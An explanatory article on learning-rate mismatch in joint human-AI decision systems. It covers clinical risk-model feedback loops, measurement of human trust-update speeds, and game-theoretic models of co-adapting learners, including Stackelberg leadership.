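# Learning-rate mismatch between humans and AI in joint decision systems

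## Two learners in one decision system

In a joint human-AI system, a person or group and an AI system together produce one decision or action. Examples are a doctor working with a program that flags patients at risk, and a loan officer working with a credit score. In many such systems, both sides keep learning after the work has begun. The doctor revises habits, and engineers retrain the program on records of the work. Learning-rate mismatch is a difference in how fast the two sides learn. It usually comes with differences in how complicated a lesson each side can absorb at once and how each finds out about its mistakes.

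Designers and auditors of these systems have three distortions to look for. Dyssynchrony occurs when the human and the AI change out of step with each other, so each acts on an outdated picture of the other. Suppression of human input occurs when human information that would still improve the joint decision goes unused, or when people stop producing it. Amplification of human bias occurs when the AI learns a human error and returns a larger version of it to people. Much of the evidence offered for these distortions comes from studies that never varied learning speed, so it can't establish whether a difference in speed causes them.

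### A hospital ward and its risk model

In October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began full use of a model called CHARTwatch on its general internal medicine ward. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every hour, a script pulls the latest laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases, estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating, and sorts the patients into high, medium and low risk. When a patient is rated high risk, the system pages the doctors and the nurse in charge, which happens about 2.6 times a day on a ward of some 84 patients. The clinicians then decide whether to monitor the patient more often, call intensive care, discuss palliative care, or do nothing.

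The team developed the model on admissions from 2011 to 2019 to predict four events: death on the ward, transfer to intensive care, transfer to a small unit for sicker patients, and transfer to palliative care. The three transfers are clinicians' decisions, so the model learned to predict how doctors at St. Michael's respond to very ill patients as well as which patients die.

Retraining on records from after the launch would add a complication, because the ward now treats patients differently when the model flags them. Suppose an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the treatment works and the patient goes home. The record shows worrying blood tests and a good outcome, and a model retrained on such records will rate similar patients as lower risk. Pou-Prom and colleagues cite this loop as a reason for caution and leave retraining as an open problem. In *Feedback loops in intensive care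 unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call such a model a victim of its own success, and they also describe the reverse case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In their hypothetical example, a model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get one and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

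*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the self-fulfilling version on records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. The simulated clinician follows the model with probability γ, which represents the level of trust. When the model wrongly predicts death and the clinician follows it, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment, and the record shows a death. All other records stay accurate. The model then retrains on these records.

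In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die in any case, a model with a false positive rate of 20% (the starting value in the simulation) raises 180 false alarms among the 900 survivors. With full trust (γ = 1), the next batch of training data contains 280 deaths instead of 100; with γ = 0.5, it contains 190. Under full trust, the false positive rate rose with each update. In a logistic regression, the AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed level throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), constant retraining worked better than leaving the model alone when there was no loop, but when the loop was present, a model trained on the earliest records and never retrained did better.

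The simulation partly varied how fast the machine learned, but not how fast the clinician did. In the runs where the clinician's trust changed, it changed once per model update. False alarms rose most after a single small correction on the newest batch alone. A single correction on all the data so far, including the original training records, did about as well as a complete refit on the same data. The choice of retraining data seems to have mattered more than how far each update moved the model.

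The estimated harm is much smaller for CHARTwatch itself. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, then used the results to set up retraining simulations. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the effects added up over time. The simulations varied how often an alert led to effective treatment, how many deteriorating patients the model caught, the type of model and the retraining frequency, but not how fast clinicians learn.

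### Which side learns faster

An update is any lasting change in how a learner responds, such as a retrained model or a revised habit. The update interval is the time between updates, and the step size is the share of the remaining error that one update removes. Together they determine learning speed, which is the time a learner needs to halve its remaining error.

People can learn faster than the machine they work with, as they probably did on the ward that used CHARTwatch. The model scores patients every hour, and a full run over the ward takes about two and a half minutes, but scoring doesn't change the model. Pou-Prom and colleagues mention no retraining in the first 19 months, and in 2025 Colacci and colleagues were still gathering evidence on whether to retrain. After an alert, the ward's protocol calls for vital signs every four hours. Staff followed it for an average of 65% of alerts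 in the first months and 74% in the winter of 2021–22. This is modest evidence of learning, since the weekly figure had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in both periods. About 100 resident doctors also receive the training each year, so the rise describes the ward more than any one doctor.

People can also change what a model is supposed to predict. In 2016 a committee of experts issued international guidelines that replaced the old definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with one based on organ dysfunction. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recounts that models trained on the old definition then performed erratically against the new one. The experts had made a very large update all at once, while the models still relied on what they had learned from the old definition.

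A deployed language model learns at more than one speed, so a single figure for its learning speed would mislead an auditor. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, may stay fixed for months until retraining changes them, usually for every user at once. Within a conversation, the model adapts in seconds. If a user corrects it or pastes in an example, its answers change from the next reply on. This adaptation doesn't change the weights, and it ends with the conversation unless the product stores notes for later use. After six weeks with the same model, a person may know a good deal about where it fails, but its weights will be the same, and the person may still have to type the same correction every morning.

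Some systems do update the model quickly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform on which radiologists correct the outlines that a model draws on scans, and the corrected cases go into retraining in near real time. The model's pace still depends on how quickly the radiologists make corrections, and the guide advises against retraining without human oversight.

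### What each side learns, and from what

Complexity here means how much changes in one update. Retraining CHARTwatch would re-estimate the weights of many laboratory values and vital signs at once, along with interactions among them that no clinician could list. A doctor's update involves far fewer variables, something like "a high-risk page deserves a visit".

A single scale from simple to complex does not capture the fact that a human may draw on information the machine lacks. During testing, the St. Michael's team removed medication records and nurses' notes from CHARTwatch's inputs because the database connections had caused problems. This did not affect the model's measured performance, but a doctor who reads the notes can learn from them, and CHARTwatch cannot, however often it is retrained.

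A feedback channel is how a learner finds out how well it did. The doctor has several, such as the patient's condition, new test results and colleagues' remarks. The model has the outcomes in the database, and it learns from these only when someone retrains it. Some lessons about CHARTwatch came from outside these channels. After staff complained that a few patients were generating a very large number of alerts, the team began in March 2022 to silence all alerts after a patient's fifth. This rule changed the alerting permanently without retraining the model.

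Feedback channels also differ in timing. Some feedback arrives after an action has ended, as when the patient has left the ward and the chart shows whether the alert was right. Other feedback arrives early enough to correct the action while it is under way, as when a doctor gives fluid, watches the blood pressure and adjusts the dose. The hourly recalculation of a risk score is also of this second kind, because it revises the assessment of a patient who is still on the ward. Such a correction counts as an update only if the doctor or the model responds differently to the next patient.

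Timely feedback can still be misleading. In one set of runs, Adam and colleagues set the clinician's trust in the model, γ, to one minus the model's last false positive rate. This slowed the growth in false alarms with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, but not with a random forest. The simulated clinician judged the model by its false positive rate on the original training records, and for the random forest that rate was falling, so trust rose when it should have dropped. Faster learning would not have helped, because the clinician was already learning at every update, but in the wrong direction.

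### Bryant's three distortions

In *Augmented Humanity* (2021), Peter Bryant of IE Business School in Madrid turned these differences into a general theory. In his account, people learn slowly and in simple increments, mostly from results that arrive after an action has ended, while machines learn quickly and in fine detail, much of it during the action. He argues that combining the two under poor supervision will distort the joint system in one or more of three ways.

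The vocabulary is Bryant's own. A "sluggish" learner updates rarely, and an "insensitive" one changes only after a large error. A "hyperactive" learner updates very often, and a "hypersensitive" one reacts to tiny errors. "Ambiactive", borrowed from biology, describes a process that stimulates and suppresses the same thing at once. Here it means a joint system that speeds up learning on one side while holding it back on the other. Bryant uses "dyssynchronous" for a mismatch in timing and "discontinuous" for a mismatch in complexity.

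| Bryant's pattern | Which side dominates | Distortion | Hypothetical example on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Neither | Dyssynchrony | Doctors go on discounting a kind of alert that the retrained model now gets right |
| Convergence on the machine | The machine | Suppression of human input | Nurses stop voicing worries about patients whom the model rates as low risk |
| Convergence on the human | The people | Amplification of human bias | Doctors seldom send one group of patients to intensive care; the retrained model rates that group lower still, and even fewer go |

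Bryant's diagrams of learning cycles, which are more specific than the prose, plot the complexity of updates against time. In a well-matched pair, the fast learner completes two cycles for each of the slow learner's, and the curves meet at the end of each slow cycle. In a badly matched pair, the curves differ in height and cross at irregular points. Synchrony in this sense requires regular meeting points at which the slow learner has caught up, even if the two learn at different speeds.

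Another diagram shows one slow process and two fast ones over two long periods. Both fast processes run at roughly the same rate, completing two cycles for each cycle of the slow process. In the first fast process, a small part of the system changes halfway through each period, and the slow process adjusts to the change by the end of the period. In the second, half of the parts change halfway through the first period. The slow process cannot adjust to that much change, so the remaining mismatch carries into the next period, and by the end of that period every part is mismatched.

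The good and bad cases in Bryant's diagram have the same rate but differ in how much changes per cycle relative to how much the slow side can absorb, although Bryant presents the diagram as a picture of divergent rates and levels of processing. Taken literally, it suggests that a designer should worry about large updates at least as much as frequent ones, and that users could still fall behind a machine updated on a slow schedule if each release changed enough.

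The book proposes these ideas without testing them. Its preface describes it as "largely conceptual and prospective", with empirical testing still to follow. The axes have no units, and the support consists of illustrations, such as aircraft accidents and political searches that reinforce the searcher's prior views. The book reports no measurements of learning speed and no experiments that vary it, and it sets no threshold at which a mismatch becomes harmful.

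According to Bryant, differences between people and machines are complementary when well supervised and conflict when poorly supervised. A deeper problem is that, without an independent test of good supervision, this claim fits any outcome, because supervision can be called good whenever the joint system does well and poor whenever it does badly. Speed is also less closely tied to two of the patterns than to dyssynchrony. A model trained on biased decisions can pass the bias back whether anyone retrains it daily or once a decade, and nurses may fall silent because the model is usually right or because they are busy.

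Bryant supports the premise that machines learn fast by observing that advanced systems reach expert level after hours or days of training, while people need years. This compares how long each takes to become competent before the joint work starts. A mismatch inside a working system depends on how fast each side changes afterwards, and the machine may not change at all once it has been trained.

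## Measuring how fast each side learns

To compare learning speeds in a working system, an auditor needs to list every place where the machine or its users can change, and record how often each one changes, by how much, and how long feedback takes to arrive. The first two figures give the learning speed as a half-life in days, so a retrained model and a cautious doctor can be compared on the same scale.

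### What to list

A machine's weights, stored memory, prompts and thresholds can all change, but retraining dates only show changes to the weights. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn from experience, classifies agents by whether their weights change and whether they keep skills, prompts or past experience outside the weights. In its comparison, SEAL updates its weights and keeps no outside memory. Memento-Skills revises its stored skills and prompts without changing its weights, so an auditor who checked only for retraining would conclude that it never learns.

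A change belongs on the list only if it carries over to the next case, and its timing is also an unreliable guide to whether it will. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates changes that an agent makes during a task from changes that it carries into later tasks, but some changes are both. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrain their own weights in the middle of a task and keep the result.

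Thresholds, such as the St. Michael's limit of five alerts per patient, are easy to miss.

People's trust in the AI (how accurate they think it is), strategy (what they do with its output) and skill (how well they work without it) can each change, and skill can decline as well as improve. Each needs its own row because one can change while the others stay the same.

| What changes | One update | How to measure the step size | What delays the feedback |
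|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retraining | Fall in error on recent cases, as a share of the fall that a complete refit would achieve | Waiting for final outcomes or labels |
| Memory | A saved note or skill | Share of repeated errors that stop | Waiting for a user to correct the AI |
| Prompts | An edit to the standing instructions | Fall in error on a fixed set of test cases | Complaints reaching whoever edits the prompt |
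| Thresholds | A new cut-off or alert rule | Distance moved, as a share of the distance to the best cut-off | Time between reviews of the alerts |
| Trust | A new estimate of the AI's accuracy | Change in the estimate, as a share of its distance from the measured accuracy | Time until the person learns the outcome |
| Strategy | A new habit | Fall in how often the person follows wrong advice or rejects right advice | Time until the person learns the outcome |
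| Skill | A lasting change in unaided work | Change in score on cases done without the AI, as a share of the distance to a target score | Time until the person sees the results of unaided work |

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a convenient routine for collecting data on the human. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and may revise the decision, then learns whether the decision and the AI were right, and finally rates trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The first decision also measures the person's unaided skill. To calculate a half-life, though, it is better to ask how often the person expects the AI to be right, because an auditor can check an answer of 70% against the AI's actual accuracy but has nothing to check a trust rating of 7 against.

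### The error-correction rule and the half-life

The simplest model of a learner is the error-correction rule:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × error

The learner changes its expectation by the step size times the error, which is what happened minus what it expected. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) applies it to people who saw a "like" or "dislike" cue, heard a piece of music and rated it from 1 to 9. The model starts with an expected rating of 5. If a listener gives the music an 8 and the step size is 0.2, the expectation for that cue rises by 0.2 × 3, to 5.6. The researchers estimated step sizes from the ratings and did not vary them experimentally. They let the step size change with the size of the error, which the simple rule doesn't allow.

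If the right answer stays put, each update leaves a share of the gap equal to 1 − step size. After n updates, the remaining share is (1 − step size)ⁿ. Setting this to one half, solving for n and multiplying by the update interval gives the half-life:

half-life = update interval × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − step size)

A hypothetical hospital retrains its model every 30 days, and each retraining closes 60% of the model's remaining gap. The gap's half-life is 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 23 days. A clinician at the hospital learns the outcome of four cases a month, one every 7.5 days, and closes 5% of their own remaining gap each time. Halving that gap takes 13.5 outcomes, or about 101 days, so the model learns about 4.5 times faster.

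Both figures simplify how the learning happens. The model does not change for 30 days and then jumps past the halfway point, so the clinician is the only one learning for most of the month. The clinician's estimate fluctuates because the AI is either right or wrong on each case, and the 101-day figure describes its average path. A larger step would shorten the half-life but make the estimate fluctuate more. With a constant step size s, the variance of the estimate settles at s/(2 − s) times the variance of a single outcome. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a clinician with a 5% step will typically be off by about 6 percentage points even after years of practice, and one with a 50% step by about 23.

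The formula also leaves out feedback delay. Suppose the outcomes used for retraining take 60 days to become final, while the clinician learns the outcome of each case immediately. After the patient population changes, the model needs roughly 83 days to close half the gap, and its speed advantage over the clinician falls from 4.5 times to about 1.2 times. An audit should report the delay alongside the half-life, since a team can sometimes shorten one without changing the other.

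### How fast people revise their trust

The 5% figure for the invented clinician is plausible. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each of the 7,200 trials, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right on the next one. The experiment varied the AI's accuracy but not how fast anyone learned, and the AI did not learn.

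On average, the estimates moved in the right direction at about half the speed of an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a learner treats its starting belief as if it rested on some number of imagined past cases. If that number is 10, the learner moves its estimate 1/11 of the way toward the first real outcome and 1/20 of the way toward the tenth. It needs 10 outcomes to halve the gap between its estimate and the true value, and 20 more to halve it again. If people behave at all like this, their half-life gets longer with experience, and a half-life measured on newcomers will overstate how fast experienced people learn.

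People also learn in jumps, which the average hides. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. The ones that did change closed about 19% of the gap between the old estimate and the outcome. A person who moved that far every time would have a half-life of about 3.3 outcomes. If only a third of outcomes produce a move, the average step is about 6% and the half-life is nearly 11 outcomes. For a clinician who sees four outcomes a month, the half-life would be 24 days in the first case, about the same as the invented model's, and 80 days in the second. These conversions are rough because they treat a move as equally likely after every outcome, when bigger surprises made one more likely, and because they assume that a rate from a short online experiment holds on a ward.

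Participants can learn something without changing their estimate, since someone whose belief rises from 70% to 71% may not bother to move the slider. But those who never moved it in 30 trials finished an average of 29.5 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 for everyone else, so they were not simply right from the start.

Trust can also depart from the error-correction rule after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. Willingness therefore fell by at most 10 percentage points after the first failure and by 27 after the second. With a constant step size, the second drop would have been no larger than the first. The robot's apologies also restored some trust, so people were learning from more than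 its performance. The study did not vary the speed of learning.

### Different lessons, different speeds

Trust in an AI is made up of several beliefs. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle, along with its stated confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no visible solution, so participants could learn only what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence signalled an error. Every group received feedback equally often, but what there was to learn differed.

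With the overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers fitted an error-correction model with separate learning rates for general trust in the AI and for sensitivity to its confidence. The rate for general trust was 0.46 after the AI's errors and 0.29 after its correct answers. The rate for sensitivity was 0.05 after errors and 0.55 after correct answers.

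These rates can't go into the half-life formula, because the model applies them to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the believed chance that the AI is right. At the start, participants believed that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. With the fitted rates, one error at that confidence level lowers the belief to about 58%, and one correct answer raises it to about 67%. Trust falls faster than it grows here partly because the error is more surprising. With the underconfident AI, the rate was instead higher after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14), so people don't always learn most from an AI's mistakes.

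After 30 trials with reversed confidence, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. These non-learners revised their general trust about as fast as the successful learners did, but they were much slower to revise their reading of the confidence signal. After an AI error, that rate was 0.015 for non-learners and 0.50 for learners. Measuring only a single half-life for trust would not have revealed this difference.

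### When no outcomes arrive

All these speeds depend on people finding out whether the AI was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't find out. In the first of four experiments, students answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered again. These students did learn the correct answer after each conversation. One group's chatbot argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. If the ideal is never to follow such an adviser, they closed roughly 14% of the gap per outcome, which gives a half-life of four to five outcomes.

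On the fifth question the figure went back up to 61%. The researchers had picked that question because the student was unsure of the answer, and unsure people are easier to persuade. An auditor who compares easy cases in January with hard ones in June could wrongly conclude that users are getting worse.

The second experiment was the same except that students never learned the correct answers. Reliance on the always-wrong chatbot showed no systematic change across the first four questions. On the fifth, students adopted its answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a chatbot that had been right on all four. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The always-wrong chatbot led 21% of the students who had been getting feedback to abandon the right answer, compared with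 48% of those who hadn't. Jones and colleagues came close to varying how fast people learn, but they only compared feedback with no feedback.

Even without feedback, people may react when advice contradicts something they feel sure of. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where a participant held an extreme belief and barely moved when an AI disagreed. On the next task, these participants changed their belief after seeing the AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Adjusting for the person, the round and the kind of recommendation reduced the difference to less than one percentage point. The study did not vary learning speed either.

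Calculating the half-life therefore means counting the outcomes a person learns, not the cases they handle. A clinician who handles 40 alerts a month but finds out whether the alert was correct for only four has an update interval of 7.5 days, and one who never finds out has no finite half-life. Successful treatment can hide whether an alert was correct from both clinicians and a retrained model.

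### How often researchers watch both sides learn

When people and AI both keep changing, the result is what Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) called a "dynamic mismatch" in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, a concept paper without data. Observations of it are still scarce. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, 11 followed people and AI beyond a single episode. Neither side adapted in 23 of the 50, only people adapted in 12, only the AI adapted in 8, and both adapted in 7. The review cites three works as evidence of mutual adaptation over several sessions. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these counts don't estimate how common each design is in the field. They do show how little evidence there is about slow changes such as loss of skill, which a one-episode study cannot detect.

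An earlier review seems to contradict this. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, classified 69 of 82 papers as describing two-way adaptation. But they searched for terms such as "co-learning" and "mutual adaptation" and only included papers with two-way learning, so the high share results from how they selected papers. Much of the evidence is also weak. Of 77 papers (the review's total shifts between 82 and 77), 23 had no participant numbers and another 15 had fewer than ten participants. Only 2 of the 77 reported learning rates as a measure of performance, so designers will find very few published rates to use. One of those two tested an interface controlled by muscle signals with seven people.

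## Predicting where two coupled learners settle

A half-life describes one learner closing a fixed gap, but when two learners adapt to each other, the gap moves because each changes the conditions the other is learning about. A single learner that keeps making small improvements should end at a point where no small change helps. In *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out that no similar guarantee holds when several learners' results depend on one another. A designer therefore has to work out whether the pair will settle and, if so, where.

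### A person and a decoder

A decoder is the algorithm in a neural or muscle interface that turns body signals into commands. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, models a person who uses one to move a cursor to a target. In the simplest version the target is at distance 1. The person produces a signal of strength E, the decoder multiplies it by D, and the cursor lands at DE. Each side has a cost to reduce, made up of the squared miss and a penalty for its own effort:

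person's cost = (1 − DE)² + λE²

machine's cost = (1 − DE)² + λD²

The number λ sets how much effort counts compared with accuracy. The person's effort is muscle or neural activity, while the penalty on the decoder keeps its multiplier from growing too large.

The pair settles where neither side can do better by changing alone, so the resting points are Nash equilibria. For λ between 0 and 1, the pair can settle at either E = D = √(1 − λ) or E = D = −√(1 − λ). At the positive point with λ = 0.1, E and D are both about 0.95 and the cursor lands at 0.90, because covering the last tenth of the distance isn't worth the effort. At the negative point, the person signals in the wrong direction and the decoder reverses the signal, which works equally well. If λ is above 1, the penalty on effort is so large that E and D both fall to zero and the cursor doesn't move.

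Both sides learn by gradient descent. After each target, a learner changes its number by its learning rate times the slope of its loss, in the direction that lowers that loss. The person's learning rate is a and the machine's is b. Near a resting point, if the machine's number stays fixed, one update removes a share 2a of the person's remaining gap, so a learning rate of 0.5 closes the gap in a single update. Above 0.5, the learner overshoots. At 1, it lands equally far on the other side of the resting point and swings back and forth forever.

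For λ = 0.5, Madduri shows that the pair settles when a and b are both between 0 and 1, and settles fastest when both are 0.5. Neither side's limit depends on how fast the other learns, but this is true only when λ = 0.5, because there a small change by one side doesn't change the other side's slope.

### When two fast learners overshoot

The thesis does not give limits for other values of λ, but its method can be extended to find them. Let e be the person's distance from the resting point and d the machine's. Near that point, one simultaneous update gives:

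new e = (1 − 2a)e − a(2 − 4λ)d

new d = (1 − 2b)d − b(2 − 4λ)e

The last term in each line is the influence of the other learner. For λ between 0 and 1, and with both learning rates below 1, repeated updates shrink the two distances to zero only if

4(1 − a)(1 − b) > ab(2 − 4λ)²

At λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, which gives Madduri's result. At λ = 0.1, the limit on each learning rate depends on the other rate. If the person learns slowly, with a = 0.05, the machine's learning rate can go up to about 0.97. That limit falls to about 0.61 at a = 0.5 and about 0.34 at a = 0.75.

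In this model, two fast learners are less stable than a fast one paired with a slow one. A pair with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.95 settles, but a pair with both rates at 0.6 does not, even though either learner would settle at 0.6 if the other stayed fixed. This happens because both correct the same error. When the cursor falls short, the person pushes harder and the decoder raises its multiplier, so together they overshoot. Then both back off too far. When both rates are 0.6, each swing is 16% larger than the last. This fits the definition of dyssynchrony even though the two learn at the same speed, because each responds to a setting that the other is still changing.

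The equations also show that an auditor can't predict how the pair will behave from each learner's half-life alone. With λ = 0.1 and both learning rates at 0.05, either learner would halve its gap in 6.6 updates if the other were fixed. Together they halve the cursor's distance from its final position in about 3.5 updates, because both are correcting it. But the cursor can land in the right place even if the person is pushing too hard and the decoder is multiplying too little. Only the effort penalties correct that imbalance, and halving it takes about 34 updates. An auditor who tracked only accuracy would conclude that learning had finished while the person was still pushing too hard.

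These results hold only for small disturbances near a resting point. The model also assumes that both sides update at the same moments, that their learning rates never change, and that the person can sense the slope of their own cost function, an ability Madduri describes as biologically debatable. Simulated learners still reached the predicted points when they had to estimate the slope from noisy trials. The algebra covers every pair of learning rates, but those 100 runs tested only one, with 0.005 for the person and 0.0025 for the machine. Another simulation, with ten signal channels and λ = 0.25, brought the cursor 75% of the way to the target, as predicted. Madduri later tested the framework on people using a muscle interface.

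### What it is worth to lead

Learning rates determine whether this pair settles, but they don't appear in the formula for the resting points. As long as each side treats the other's current setting as given, making one side learn faster can't move those points.

The point where the two learners settle does move if one side anticipates the other's best reply. Game theorists call that side the leader and the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. The cost functions above are enough to calculate how much the leader gains, although the thesis doesn't do so. For any decoder setting D, the person's best reply is E = D/(D² + λ). If λ = 0.1 and an engineer chooses D to minimize the machine's cost given this reply, the best D is about 0.70 instead of 0.95. The person compensates by raising E from 0.95 to 1.19.

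| λ = 0.1 | Cursor lands at | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side leads | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| The machine leads | 0.83 | 0.171 | 0.078 |

The machine's cost falls by 22% and the person's rises by 71%, even though both have the same target. As the leader, the machine saves effort by leaving more of the work to the person. If the person led, the costs would be reversed.

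### Why the faster side can end up following

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower of two learners can lead. It studies people who adapt to a decision rule to get a better result from it, such as loan applicants who open many credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work treated the decision-maker as the leader and assumed that people adapted at once to each new rule. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and let the decision-maker choose how often to update.

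The running example is a spam filter. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. A designer who expects this will choose a filter that still works after the spammers have adapted, so the designer leads. If the filter instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, an email written to beat the current filter will face a different one by the afternoon. The spammer's clicks for the week then depend almost entirely on the retrained versions, so the best email is the one that causes the most favourable retraining. In this case the spammers lead and the filter follows, because the filter adapts much faster than they do.

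The same reasoning applies beyond spam. Between two updates by the slow side, the fast side has time to reach its best reply. The slow side's results therefore depend on that reply, not on the situation it saw when choosing. If it learns from its results, it will come to account for the reply when choosing. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then came back to work.

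The proof requires the two speeds to be far enough apart for the fast side to get very close to its best reply between the slow side's updates. When the decision-maker is the slow side and people improve by gradient descent on a well-behaved cost, a fixed number of their updates per round is enough. In other cases, the result holds in the limit as that number grows. People must also learn well enough that their average result approaches what the best single choice would have given them, counting the decision-maker's reaction. Finally, the decision-maker has to know how fast people adapt, and people can't change their own pace. If both sides could choose their speed and both wanted to lead, each would slow down to make the other follow, and Zrnic and colleagues remark that this could prevent any interaction at all.

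The theory describes everyone's behaviour as a single combined action, and this may be the hardest assumption for a hospital or a bank to meet. The drivers met it by coordinating. A doctor acting alone barely affects a model that retrains on the records of a hundred doctors, and so has little reason to consider how the model will respond.

A decision-maker can do better by following than by leading. One example is a linear regression that predicts an outcome from features people can shift by up to some distance B. When the decision-maker leads, it gives the features little weight because it expects people to shift them as far as they can, which they do. When people lead, they do better to hold back and never shift by more than 1, because larger shifts would lead the decision-maker to discount the features. If B = 2 and the true weights have length 1, the decision-maker's loss, excluding unavoidable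 noise, is 0.25 when people lead and 0.40 when they follow. People raise their predicted outcomes by 0.50 when they lead and by 0.40 when they follow. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, which sorts cases into two classes. Here, only people whose true label is negative can shift their features. Neither side does worse when these people lead, and under some conditions both do strictly better. In simulations with 100 data points, the fast side made 200 updates for each update by the slow side. When B was 2 and the chance of a positive label was 10% or 50%, both sides did better with people leading. Who led made no difference in the long run when that chance was 90%, or when B was 1.

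The simulations varied relative speed only by making each side the fast one in turn, and they had no human participants. "Both sides" also doesn't cover everyone, because the people's side of the calculation counts only how much the shifted features raise the scores of those who shift them. In determining which order is preferred, it leaves out the interests of applicants with a true positive label, who don't game the system.

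### Seven machine speeds

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether real people behave like the players in these theories. They ran three experiments online, each with 20 different people. A participant moved a cursor left or right to set a number h between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on h and on a number m, which the machine set and the participant never saw. The two sides had different goals:

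person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

For a given m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15, and for a given h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at the Nash equilibrium, h = m = −0.2.

Substituting m = h into the person's cost and then minimising it gives the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person. The cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so m = 0.2 as well. The table lists these two points and two others that matter for the later experiments. The paper gives the positions, and the costs follow from the formulas.

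| Where the pair settles | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side's guess about the other's reactions is correct | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the experiment on speed, the machine used gradient descent. With these costs, each update moves m toward h by a fraction α of the distance between them, so α is the machine's step size. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each participant completed two 40-second trials at each value, in random order. The machine updated 60 times a second, so its half-life was about 3.8 seconds at α = 0.003 and 0.4 seconds at α = 0.03. At α = 1, it copied the person's number at every update.

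As the machine got faster, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the person. People's choices did not differ significantly from the Nash value of −0.2 at α = 0, or from the Stackelberg value of 0.2 at α = 1. The person's calculated cost is 44% lower at the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the machine's is unchanged. The faster machine became the follower, as Zrnic and colleagues would predict.

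This would not have happened if people had followed the gradient of their own cost. That gradient treats m as fixed, so it is zero only where h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine still stops only where m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, whatever the learning rates. The resting points in Madduri's model don't depend on the learning rates either.

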